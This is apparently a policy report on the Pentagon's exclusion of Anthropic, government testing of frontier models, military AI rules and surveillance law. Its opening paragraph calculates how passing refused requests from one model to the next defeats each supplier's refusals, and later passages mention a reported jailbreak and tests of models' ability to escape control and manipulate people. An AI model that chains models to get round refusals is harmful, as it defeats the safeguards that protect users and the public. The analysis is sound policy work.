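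Easy switching can also weaken the suppliers' limits. Suppose three models refuse an improper request 90, 70 and 40 per cent of the time. A user who has only the strictest model gets an answer 10 per cent of the time. If the software passes each refused request to the next model, and the refusals are independent, the user gets an answer about 75 per cent of the time. Models often refuse the same things, which would lower that figure. It could not fall below 60 per cent, because the most permissive model answers that often by itself. A system that logged refusals and sent repeated ones to a reviewer would reduce the problem, provided the reviewer was willing to stop the request.

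Allied governments face a similar choice. NATO has acquired its own Maven system. Wei and Shu argue that allies need shared rules for recording data, checking outputs and authorising actions, but don't need to use the same models. An ally could then keep a supplier that Washington had excluded. If allies had to use the same models, a dispute between the Pentagon and one American company could change the tools that other countries' armed forces use.

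### Open weights, state-run models and longer handovers

With an open-weight model, the department holds its own copy, which no supplier can take back. But the copy does not improve by itself, and the best open models have generally been weaker than the best proprietary ones, so Michael's fear of a model that falls behind applies here too. The department would also need its own computers, security staff and engineers to do work that a supplier now does. If the developer stopped publishing new models, the department would eventually have to switch anyway.

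A government could go further and train a model itself. It would then control the whole system, but it would have to pay for computing power, compete with AI companies for researchers, and keep spending as the technology advanced. The model would also have no outside developer to set limits or notice faults. A smaller government-run model might be a sensible compromise. It could handle basic translation and summaries if a commercial service failed, without having to match the best models.

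Governments could protect themselves more cheaply through contracts. A continuity clause could require a supplier to give notice before leaving, keep an approved version running and help with the handover. Wei and Shu note that public-sector guidance on buying AI already stresses the right to return to an earlier version and to evaluate a new one before deployment. These terms would make a sudden withdrawal much less dangerous, though they would not remove Michael's worry about updates.

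The drawback for a careful developer is that it might have to keep serving a customer after learning of a use it considers wrong. In an extreme case, an Israeli cloud contract reportedly forbids Google and Amazon from suspending service even for a breach of their terms. A narrower clause could keep existing, permitted uses running during the handover and let the supplier refuse new ones. A six-month handover would have been too short for Claude's removal, but nine months would have covered it with nearly two months to spare.

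## What happens to government expertise and model testing

A government that can switch models easily still needs people who can tell whether the new model works. Some of those people work for AI developers. When a developer leaves government work, or the government shuts it out, officials may lose early access to its new models, joint research, a source of recruits and the engineers who worked beside them. These losses could weaken oversight even if the replacement supplier were just as careful.

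An engineer with a security clearance can watch how analysts use a model and explain why it fails at a task. Some of this advice is specific to one model, so the Pentagon needs less help with Claude once it has stopped using Claude, and OpenAI's engineers can explain OpenAI's models. But engineers can also give advice that applies to every model, such as how to tell whether a model is unable to do something or has learned to refuse it. Replacing the lost engineers may take time, since Anthropic waited 18 months for its own clearance. A supplier's engineers also have little reason to point out faults that would lose their employer a contract.

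Joint research combines a developer's knowledge of how it trained a model with a government's secret knowledge of weapons and enemies. Anthropic's July 2025 Pentagon award included an exchange of technical findings, which the exclusion cut short.

The effect on recruitment is harder to trace. The Draper laboratory continued to recruit MIT graduates after MIT gave up the laboratory, but an agency that calls a company a security risk may find that company's staff less willing to join. No published count shows whether this has happened. People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, later joined Anthropic, as Rozen and Soni reported for Reuters. In June 2025, the Army recruited some technical advisers from its suppliers when it commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers. One was Palantir's Shyam Sankar,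 who later said that replacing Claude had no operational impact. An adviser like Sankar knows the technology well but has a stake in what the government concludes about it.

Early access lets government testers find a dangerous ability before the public can use it. Unlike the other three, early access doesn't depend on the government being a customer.

### The nuclear classifier

The clearest example of joint research is a tool for spotting attempts to use Claude to help build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The work began in April 2024, when NNSA specialists started "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, or attacking it to find its weaknesses. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed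 this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

After a year of these tests, Anthropic and the NNSA began building a classifier to separate worrying conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic describes the main obstacle as secrecy. The NNSA could not share classified information about weapons, and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. The NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic then generated artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. They repeated this process to make the classifier more precise.

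In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Because its only errors were missed harmful prompts, these figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the tests used more than 300 prompts. In a set of 300, about 219 would be harmful, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of them.

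Testing 81 harmless prompts is too few to rule out a problem with false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a 44 per cent chance of making no mistakes on them. In real use, if one conversation in 1,000 were worrying, that classifier would correctly flag 948 of the 1,000 worrying conversations in a million and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real.

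Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic has not published an error rate for real traffic.

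President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 put the project in doubt. A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The NNSA also issued stop-work orders, but whether they covered the classifier is not publicly known. The California court suspended the President's order on 26 March and later ruled it unlawful, so the order no longer prevents the NNSA and Anthropic from working together. Neither is known to have said whether they are doing so.

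The classifier runs on Anthropic's own systems, so the ban could not switch it off. But new models may contain more information about nuclear physics, and people may find new ways to disguise their questions. Without the NNSA, Anthropic would have to update the warning signs and check the results without access to the secrets behind them. The government would no longer see what each new Claude model could reveal to a would-be bomb maker. Anthropic had planned to share the method with other developers through an industry body, so the NNSA could do similar work with another company that volunteered.

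The NNSA has also lost staff for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a Government Accountability Office finding that the agency had lost more staff than it had gained through recent hiring. Overseeing nuclear material security is different work from testing AI models, and the finding does not show that the AI project lost anyone. But both need nuclear specialists, and an agency short of them will find it harder to lend some to an AI company, whether or not the government favours that company.

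### Testing a company the Pentagon will not buy from

The NNSA tested Claude for nuclear risks without buying anything. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, also tests models without buying anything, and its agreements with developers are separate from Pentagon contracts.

| Arrangement | Date | Developers | What it provides for |
|---|---|---|---|
| First CAISI agreements | August 2024, later renegotiated | Anthropic, OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after release; joint research on testing and reducing risks |
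| New CAISI agreements | May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Evaluation before release; research on abilities and security risks |
| NNSA partnership | From April 2024 | Anthropic | Tests of nuclear knowledge; work on the classifier |
| Executive order 14409 | June 2026 | Any that volunteer | Classified tests of hacking ability; up to 30 days' early access |

The descriptions of the CAISI agreements come from public announcements, which omit how many days of access CAISI gets, whether a developer can veto publication, what happens if testers find something alarming, and what changed when CAISI renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Rozen and Soni report a few details of the work. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards so that testers could measure capabilities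 the safeguards might otherwise hide. Microsoft also agreed to build shared datasets and testing procedures with government scientists.

CAISI, the government's main testing body, gained agreements with three more developers two months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. All four companies that won Pentagon awards in 2025 now have testing agreements, including xAI, which has the weakest safety record of the four in the Future of Life Institute's index. Before May, CAISI had announced no agreement with xAI, although the Pentagon had already accepted xAI's model for classified work. Judged by these agreements, the government gained access to the replacements, whereas under the adverse-selection argument it would know less about its suppliers as careful developers leave.

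Part of the reason was Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials when the company announced it in April. Anthropic, a safety-focused developer that the Pentagon had excluded, so helped persuade the government to test other developers' models.

### Whether tests of Claude continued during the ban

The President ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Testing a model is a kind of use, and the order had no announced exception for it. The order applied to civilian agencies such as CAISI for 27 days, until the court's injunction.

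Some government testing of Anthropic's models took place around that time. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, Anthropic thanks outside testers, including government organisations, for examining the model's skill at hacking, its potential to escape human control, its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its ability to manipulate people. Anthropic first made the model available to its own staff on 24 February, three days before the ban, so much of this testing probably happened while the ban was in force or just after it. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, but the card does not name the government organisations, so it does not show whether an American agency was among them.

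The evidence for later months is stronger. Finley (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that US intelligence agencies worked with Anthropic to use Mythos against the government's secure computer systems. An unnamed official said that the model identified weaknesses within hours. Senator Mark Warner had said on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", citing General Joshua Rudd, who runs both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Pentagon's cyberwarfare command. The official cautioned that finding a weakness in a few hours does not mean exploiting it in that time.

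The Next Web (2026) also points out that this was an authorised test, not a breach, and that Warner used it to argue for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. The agencies were using Mythos to test their networks. They would have learned a good deal about the model too, but its results on government computers don't show whether it has hidden faults or might deceive its users.

The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so part of the department was learning from Anthropic's most capable model while the department's lawyers defended the decision to call the company a supply chain risk.

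But DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the NSA had lost access to the newer Mythos 5 by 23 June. This is the most direct public evidence that the exclusion reduced what a national security agency could examine. A second dispute may have contributed. On 12 June the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version released to the public, because it was worried about a reported jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the order was unwarranted but disabled both models for all customers to comply. The Commerce Department agreed to lift the restrictions on about 1 July, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

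Civilian agencies faced uncertainty as well as restrictions. In June, agencies wanted to use Mythos but had no White House guidance on using it, although the court had suspended the ban more than two months earlier (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, 2026). Officials who fear that a permitted project might later be banned will tend to wait. By September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, was describing Anthropic and Trump as "in tune" (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026).

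The amount of knowledge the government loses when a developer leaves also depends on how unusual that developer's models are. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to the administration to oppose the restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. If they were right, agencies could learn much of what they needed to know about AI hacking by testing other companies' models. But those tests could not reveal faults particular to Claude, which millions of people and many government contractors use.

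### Classified tests under executive order 14409

Trump signed executive order 14409 at the start of June 2026, ten days before the restrictions on Anthropic's models. The order creates a secret test of how well AI models can hack. If a model scores above a secret threshold, the government labels it a "covered frontier model" and asks the developer for up to 30 days of access. Taking part is voluntary. The Associated Press says the 30 days come before public release, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says they come before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", a group of companies that get it early to protect important infrastructure.

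Keeping this kind of test secret has advantages. The NSA knows about attacks it can't describe in public, and a published test would give hackers ideas. A developer could also train its model on a published test, which would make the score less informative.

But the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside this process has both the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests. One candidate is Lincoln Laboratory, the defence laboratory that MIT kept when it gave up Draper. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also calls for public criteria for trusted partners, because companies currently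 can't tell how to qualify.

A second assessor helps only if it works independently. Suppose the NSA's test misses one dangerous model in ten. If another assessor with different methods also misses one in ten, both will miss the same model about one time in 100. If the second assessor repeats the NSA's test, it will probably make the same mistakes, and the combined failure rate will stay near one in ten.

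The order also concentrates on hacking, so even a perfect result from the NSA would give Congress little information about whether a model helps with biological weapons, misidentifies targets or makes it easier to monitor Americans.

The move gives a larger role to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. The NSA has expertise that CAISI lacks, but it also uses AI for intelligence work, and the Pentagon has excluded one of the developers whose models the NSA needs to test. If the supply chain designation limits the NSA's access to Anthropic's models, the government's new testing system will be weakest for one of the most capable developers.

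### CAISI's money, leadership and silence

CAISI has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes the center as a "tiny" division that has lost staff and has no permanent leader.

The centre receives $10 million a year. The four Pentagon awards of July 2025 were worth up to $800 million in total, or 80 times the centre's annual budget. The comparison is rough because the awards paid for development and CAISI's budget pays for testing, but it shows that the government has been willing to spend far more on development. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

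The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May but resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent body, has since also been its acting director. Agreements with developers depend on trust and regular contact, so frequent changes of director probably make them harder to use well.

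The centre has also stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It had previously published critical results, including a September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The centre could test those models without a contract or the company's permission because anyone can download them. Even if the tests continue, legislators and the public can no longer compare a developer's claims with the government's findings. The centre stopped publishing in the same summer as the move to classified testing, but no public evidence shows that one caused the other.

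Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think closer contact with the President could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, and a better-funded centre might test more models but have less freedom to report what it found. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

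American and British government bodies test AI models, but when the American government keeps its results to itself, Americans depend more on developers for evidence of safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates this dependence when it argues that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors that companies choose. The memo proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each company. It also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies, which is a pressure on government expertise unrelated to Anthropic.

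### Fewer testers at the Pentagon and fewer technologists in government

The Pentagon weakened its own testing before it fell out with Anthropic. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff from 94 to 46: 30 civilians, 15 members of the military and one senior leader. Congress created the office in 1983 because it doubted the armed services' accounts of how well their new weapons worked. The office oversees realistic tests of major systems and reports the results to Congress. It found that Microsoft's headset was making soldiers ill.

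Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, and the department and its cloud providers check each new version of a model before approving it. But those testers work for the organisations that want to use the system or sell access to it, while the office was valuable because it was independent of them. Military AI also needs more testing than most equipment, because a developer may replace a model several times a year and each version can fail differently.

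The government lost many technical staff in 2025. It closed 18F, an in-house team that built software for agencies and helped them buy it. Nearly everyone in the Defense Digital Service, a small group of technologists at the Pentagon, resigned that spring. The federal personnel office estimated that about 317,000 people left the government during the year and 68,000 joined. Most of those who left did not work in technology, and no published count shows how many understood AI.

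The Trump administration's staff cuts probably hit AI expertise harder than an across-the-board reduction would have, because they began with probationary employees. New federal employees spend their first year or two on probation, when they are easier to dismiss, and the Biden administration had hired more than 200 AI specialists in a recruitment drive in 2023 and 2024. Agencies that had just built AI teams were therefore more exposed than those that had not.

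The administration has since started hiring again. In December 2025 it announced the US Tech Force, which aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. That could bring in more AI specialists than Biden's drive did. But security clearances and training take up part of each term, and people leave just as they learn how an agency works. Private companies helped to set up the scheme and may hire its graduates. This could spread knowledge in both directions, but it may also make recruits reluctant to criticise a future employer. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, a commentary published on Federal News Network in October 2026, argued that any collective action on AI has to include rebuilding the government's expertise.

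### How Britain gets access to the same models

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, shows that a government can test frontier models without being a big military customer. By the Associated Press's figures, its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart.

The AI Security Institute has tracked AI hacking skills since 2023, making its tests harder as models improved. In April 2026 it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which found that the model was better than earlier ones at hacking puzzles and much better at simulated attacks with many steps. A month later the institute tested a newer version on its two "cyber ranges", imitation computer networks for practising attacks. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the model completed one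 range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Ten attempts are enough to prove that an attack is possible but not to measure how often it works, because a model that succeeds in three of ten could have a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent.

These tests also changed the institute's view of how fast the risk is growing. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that faster trend, though the institute could not say whether this was a new trend or a single jump. A government needs years of comparable tests to make such estimates, so lost staff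 and interrupted access can do lasting damage.

The institute tested Anthropic's next models more broadly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has separate sections on the institute's tests of the models' hacking ability, the strength of their safeguards, whether they behave as Anthropic intends, and how far people can monitor their reasoning. Microsoft has also signed a testing agreement with the institute.

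Britain's access still depends on companies' consent. In spring 2024, several developers had reportedly not yet given the institute new models before release, despite promises made at a summit the previous November. Developers have since had reasons to cooperate, because the institute finds flaws they want to fix and its approval helps their reputations. The United States could offer both benefits to a company that the Pentagon will not buy from.

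American policy can also interrupt Britain's access to models. An order that bars foreign nationals from using a model would, on its face, cover British civil servants. It isn't clear whether the institute kept its access to Mythos 5 during the restrictions in June. The institute's published tests cover what companies' models can do, not how British soldiers and spies use them. Britain has built more capacity to oversee developers, but this doesn't mean Parliament knows more about military AI than Congress does.

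### How much of the decline came from losing Anthropic

Most of the known losses have causes other than the exclusion, and several happened before it.

| Change | Date | Link to Anthropic's exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon test office cut by half | May 2025 | None; nine months earlier |
| Technology teams closed or emptied | 2025 | None |
| Pentagon's exchange of findings with Anthropic cut short | From February 2026 | Direct |
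| Nuclear classifier work put in doubt | March 2026 | Direct |
| CAISI lost two directors | April and July 2026 | None known |
| CAISI gained agreements with three developers | May 2026 | Partly a response to Mythos |
| Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Probably direct |
| CAISI stopped publishing | By August 2026 | None known |

If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, the department would probably have kept the exchange of findings, the NNSA would have had no reason to review the classifier work, and parts of the NSA might have kept Mythos 5. But the Pentagon's test office would still have only half its former staff, and CAISSI would still have only $10 million a year. If the government had excluded Anthropic but funded CAISSI at the level Britain funds its equivalent, it would probably know more than it does now about all five companies with testing agreements,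 including Anthropic.

Even the losses directly linked to the dispute came from a government decision. Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its model, but it did not refuse testing. The Pentagon could have bought from other suppliers and kept every research arrangement in place. The President's order did not separate purchases from research, so a dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons also affected a project to stop people building nuclear bombs.

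The adverse-selection argument might be stronger if a developer left and did not want to return. Anthropic wanted to resume Pentagon work and had good reasons to stay on good terms with other agencies. A developer that left because it no longer trusted the government might also stop sharing its models with CAISI and the NSA. Both arrangements are voluntary, so neither agency could make it continue. Losing one of five developers would be serious if that developer had the most capable model. Little is public about classified work, where the loss of Anthropic's engineers may have mattered more than outsiders can tell.

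Some of the damage would take time to appear, because officials would still have their knowledge of a developer's models after it left. But that knowledge would soon go out of date. The British institute estimated in February that AI hacking ability grows almost sixfold in a year. At that rate, a tester who lost access to a developer's models for a year would be judging them by results from much weaker systems.

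## Whether a supplier's limits are a form of public oversight

Anthropic's two restrictions no longer bind the Pentagon. The adverse-selection argument is based on the assumption that nothing else now imposes the same limits. Testing that assumption means asking what the law already forbids and whether a company should have been setting such limits at all.

### Who should set the limits

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) thinks only officials who answer to voters should set the terms of war. It filed a brief supporting the government with the D.C. Circuit. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) argues that a company cannot sell itself as essential to American power and then decide when the country may use its product. The institute accepts that companies may refuse to deal with the government. Thayer wrote in August that a company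 may "decline its business" but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

This argument is strong against a supplier that invents a new limit during a war, but weaker against limits the Pentagon had accepted in a contract, because accountable officials agreed to those and could choose another supplier later. Voters also cannot hold officials accountable for a secret programme they have never heard of. Members of Congress are elected too, so the argument is no reason to leave the rules to the Pentagon.

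Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), defend Anthropic's limit on surveillance. Their brief, part of their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), argues that "lawful" is a weak standard when the law has gaps and the executive interprets it in secret. For nearly a decade, the NSA collected records of almost every phone call to, from or within the United States under a law covering records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. The public did not know how broadly the government read that word. People who suspect that an agency is watching them also struggle to sue. The government argues that they cannot show they were under surveillance, and if that fails, it can claim that the case would expose state secrets.

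The best argument for private limits is that a supplier can refuse before a court or Congress learns there is a question to decide. But companies also interpret their own rules in private. The ACLU and CDT cite a report that Anthropic had not objected to the use of its tools on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. One programme under that act targets foreigners abroad but also captures the messages of many Americans who talk to them. Anthropic had decided for itself that this use was not the mass surveillance it prohibited, and no public body could correct that interpretation.

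Other legal scholars want Congress to set the rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, accepts that Anthropic may refuse to sell without conditions and that the Pentagon may then buy elsewhere. But Rozenshtein argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions, and doubts that Anthropic's refusal can restrain a government with other suppliers. A statute would bind the government whichever company it used.

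Tillipman explains that procurement is a poor substitute for such a statute because negotiating a contract involves no public debate, and the two parties can change the terms whenever they agree to. OpenAI added its clause on domestic surveillance after protests by technology workers and a boycott by users, and Sam Altman announced it on social media. The clause may be a good one, but the parties adopted it without a public process and could remove it the same way.

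Technical controls could stop a forbidden use as it happens, but Tillipman doubts that the Pentagon will tolerate them for long. Hegseth's January memorandum told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That wording can apply to a model's refusals as well as to its contract. Altman told OpenAI's staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". By March, the General Services Administration had also proposed a clause for civilian contracts that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies.

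If the decision is left to Congress, it may do nothing, or it may permit uses that a careful company would refuse. The NSA's phone records programme also rested on a statute, so a new law would need to let someone outside the agency see how officials interpret it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. S. 4656, a bill before the U.S. Congress, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

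The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a congressional researcher's explanation that this does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. An officer can assess an area and decide to deploy a weapon, which then operates by itself.

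The main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Before formal development, a weapon needs approval from the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before anyone uses it in operations, with the acquisition chief replacing the research chief. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this process for an urgent military need.

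Anthropic's prohibition was stricter, because the directive allowed senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon that Anthropic's terms would have ruled out. But the directive applies to every supplier, and it makes named officials responsible for the decision.

The Pentagon can change the directive without Congress's consent, and Congress has required only that the department keep it informed. The department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change and report each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 also requires it to notify the committees within 30 days of granting a waiver. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, but the department may add a classified annex.

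In a memorandum on AI in national security known as NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to revise the directive within 90 days. The deadline fell in early September, but no revised directive is publicly known. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hasty update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what the department would do to reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

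NSPM-11 adds little protection against surveillance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to adopt AI faster while keeping clear lines of accountability. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, it forbids agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", so an agency that believes its surveillance is lawful can continue. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. A later president could also replace it without asking Congress.

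The directive is a poor fit for much of what language models do in war, because it covers weapons and not software that helps people choose targets. In a sworn statement in June for a lawsuit against xAI, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that a government version of Grok had contributed to work on Maven during the Iran war (Just Security, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, 2026). With that system, US forces fired more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. If people approved those targets, the strikes could comply with the directive no matter how much those people relied on the software.

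### What the Pentagon may do with data it buys

Anthropic's other limit concerned surveillance, where much of the legal uncertainty is about data that agencies buy. Data brokers gather records from phone apps, websites and credit bureaus and combine them into profiles, which they sell. In a 2021 memorandum, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency said it had been buying location data from American phones for two and a half years. It kept the data in a separate database, which analysts could search with approval from the agency's own officials. US Special Operations Command bought access to a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one elsewhere.

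These records often have no names attached, but a few locations can identify someone. Suppose that in a database of a million phones, one in 5,000 is on a particular street at night and one in 2,000 is in a particular office during the working day. If the two facts are unrelated, only one phone in 10 million would match both by chance, so a phone that does match very probably belongs to the person who lives on that street and works in that office. An analyst could do this by hand for one person, while AI could do it for everyone in the database and add their web browsing and social media posts.

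American law regulates how agencies demand data much more closely than how they buy it. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, agencies need a warrant, court order or subpoena to get certain records from communications companies, but the act does not cover purchases from brokers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not explicitly regulate purchases, and the Pentagon maintains that the act does not apply to them.

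The Constitution may offer more protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the authorities needed a warrant to get seven days of a phone's past locations from a mobile network. The Defense Intelligence Agency calls this a narrow decision that did not address purchases or national security. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, has suggested that a broker can consent to the sale on its own. A court might reject both arguments, but people who do not know that an agency bought their data are unlikely to sue.

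That leaves mostly internal rules. A 2016 Pentagon manual lets staff deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe a department function requires it, and it counts information that anyone can buy as publicly available. A 2024 policy tells intelligence agencies to limit their collection of sensitive personal data as far as is feasible and consistent with their mission. According to the ACLU and CDT, neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has dealt with AI's ability to build detailed pictures of people's lives from such data.

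The two groups wrote as advocates, but an advisory panel to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence made a similar point in 2022. It said that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, yet smartphones and other products have had the same effect. Anthropic was therefore right that its surveillance limit went beyond the law. OpenAI's amended contract also restricts the use of purchased data, but only a statute would bind every supplier and agency.

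### Bills before Congress

Congress may write some limits into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared that text with the bill the full House had passed. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include strong limits. Congress had not finished the bill by early December, so none of these provisions is law.

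| Subject | Senate committee's version | House version |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Human supervision, realistic testing and a way to stop the weapon | New Pentagon policy within a year |
| AI that helps choose targets | Human judgement that increases with risk | New policy must cover it |
| Surveillance in the United States | Bans certain uses | No comparable ban known |
| Failures and near misses | Central record of incidents | Programme for reporting incidents and weaknesses |

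The Senate text would replace part of the Pentagon's discretion with law. It would forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and autonomous weapons could not use lethal force without appropriate human judgement. The text would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, which would help anyone investigating a strike like the one in Minab. But it also encourages these weapons, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

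The Senate version resembles Anthropic's two limits but may be looser than both. It uses the directive's phrase, "appropriate" human judgement, and spells out more of what that requires, but it still allows weapons that choose their own targets. Its ban on domestic surveillance is less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. It is unclear whether the ban would stop the Pentagon from analysing bought data, or whether the directive's waiver process would survive.

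A separate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without appropriate human judgement, but allow a waiver in extraordinary circumstances. The Pentagon would have to show that the weapon made no more errors than trained people doing the same job. This requirement partly addresses Anthropic's objection that Claude was not reliable enough, because better test results could lift the ban. An early version of Maven would have failed the test, since it identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow.

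The House would extend the directive to AI that materially influences decisions to use force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calling this a "big change". But the House would leave most of the details to the Pentagon, and none of the Senate proposals that Just Security examined specifies how much time an operator needs to check a recommendation.

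### Changing the supplier or the government

A reader who fears mass surveillance may support Anthropic's limits for that reason alone. One way to test the principle is to change who refuses and what they refuse. Rozenshtein imagines a government in 2029 whose supplier, xAI, will not let it use Grok for asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Someone who supports those policies would want the government to be free to drop xAI, even though xAI would be doing what Anthropic did. Readers with different politics can imagine a supplier that refuses to help with border enforcement.

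Missile defence raises the same problem without any partisan disagreement. Some companies have proposed owning the system and licensing it to the Pentagon, and critics fear that a company could then switch it off for arbitrary reasons. Tech Policy Press's *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a provision in the annual defence bill that would allow only federal employees or the armed forces to run missile defence. Someone who trusts Anthropic with a veto over surveillance might not trust another company with a veto over missile defence.

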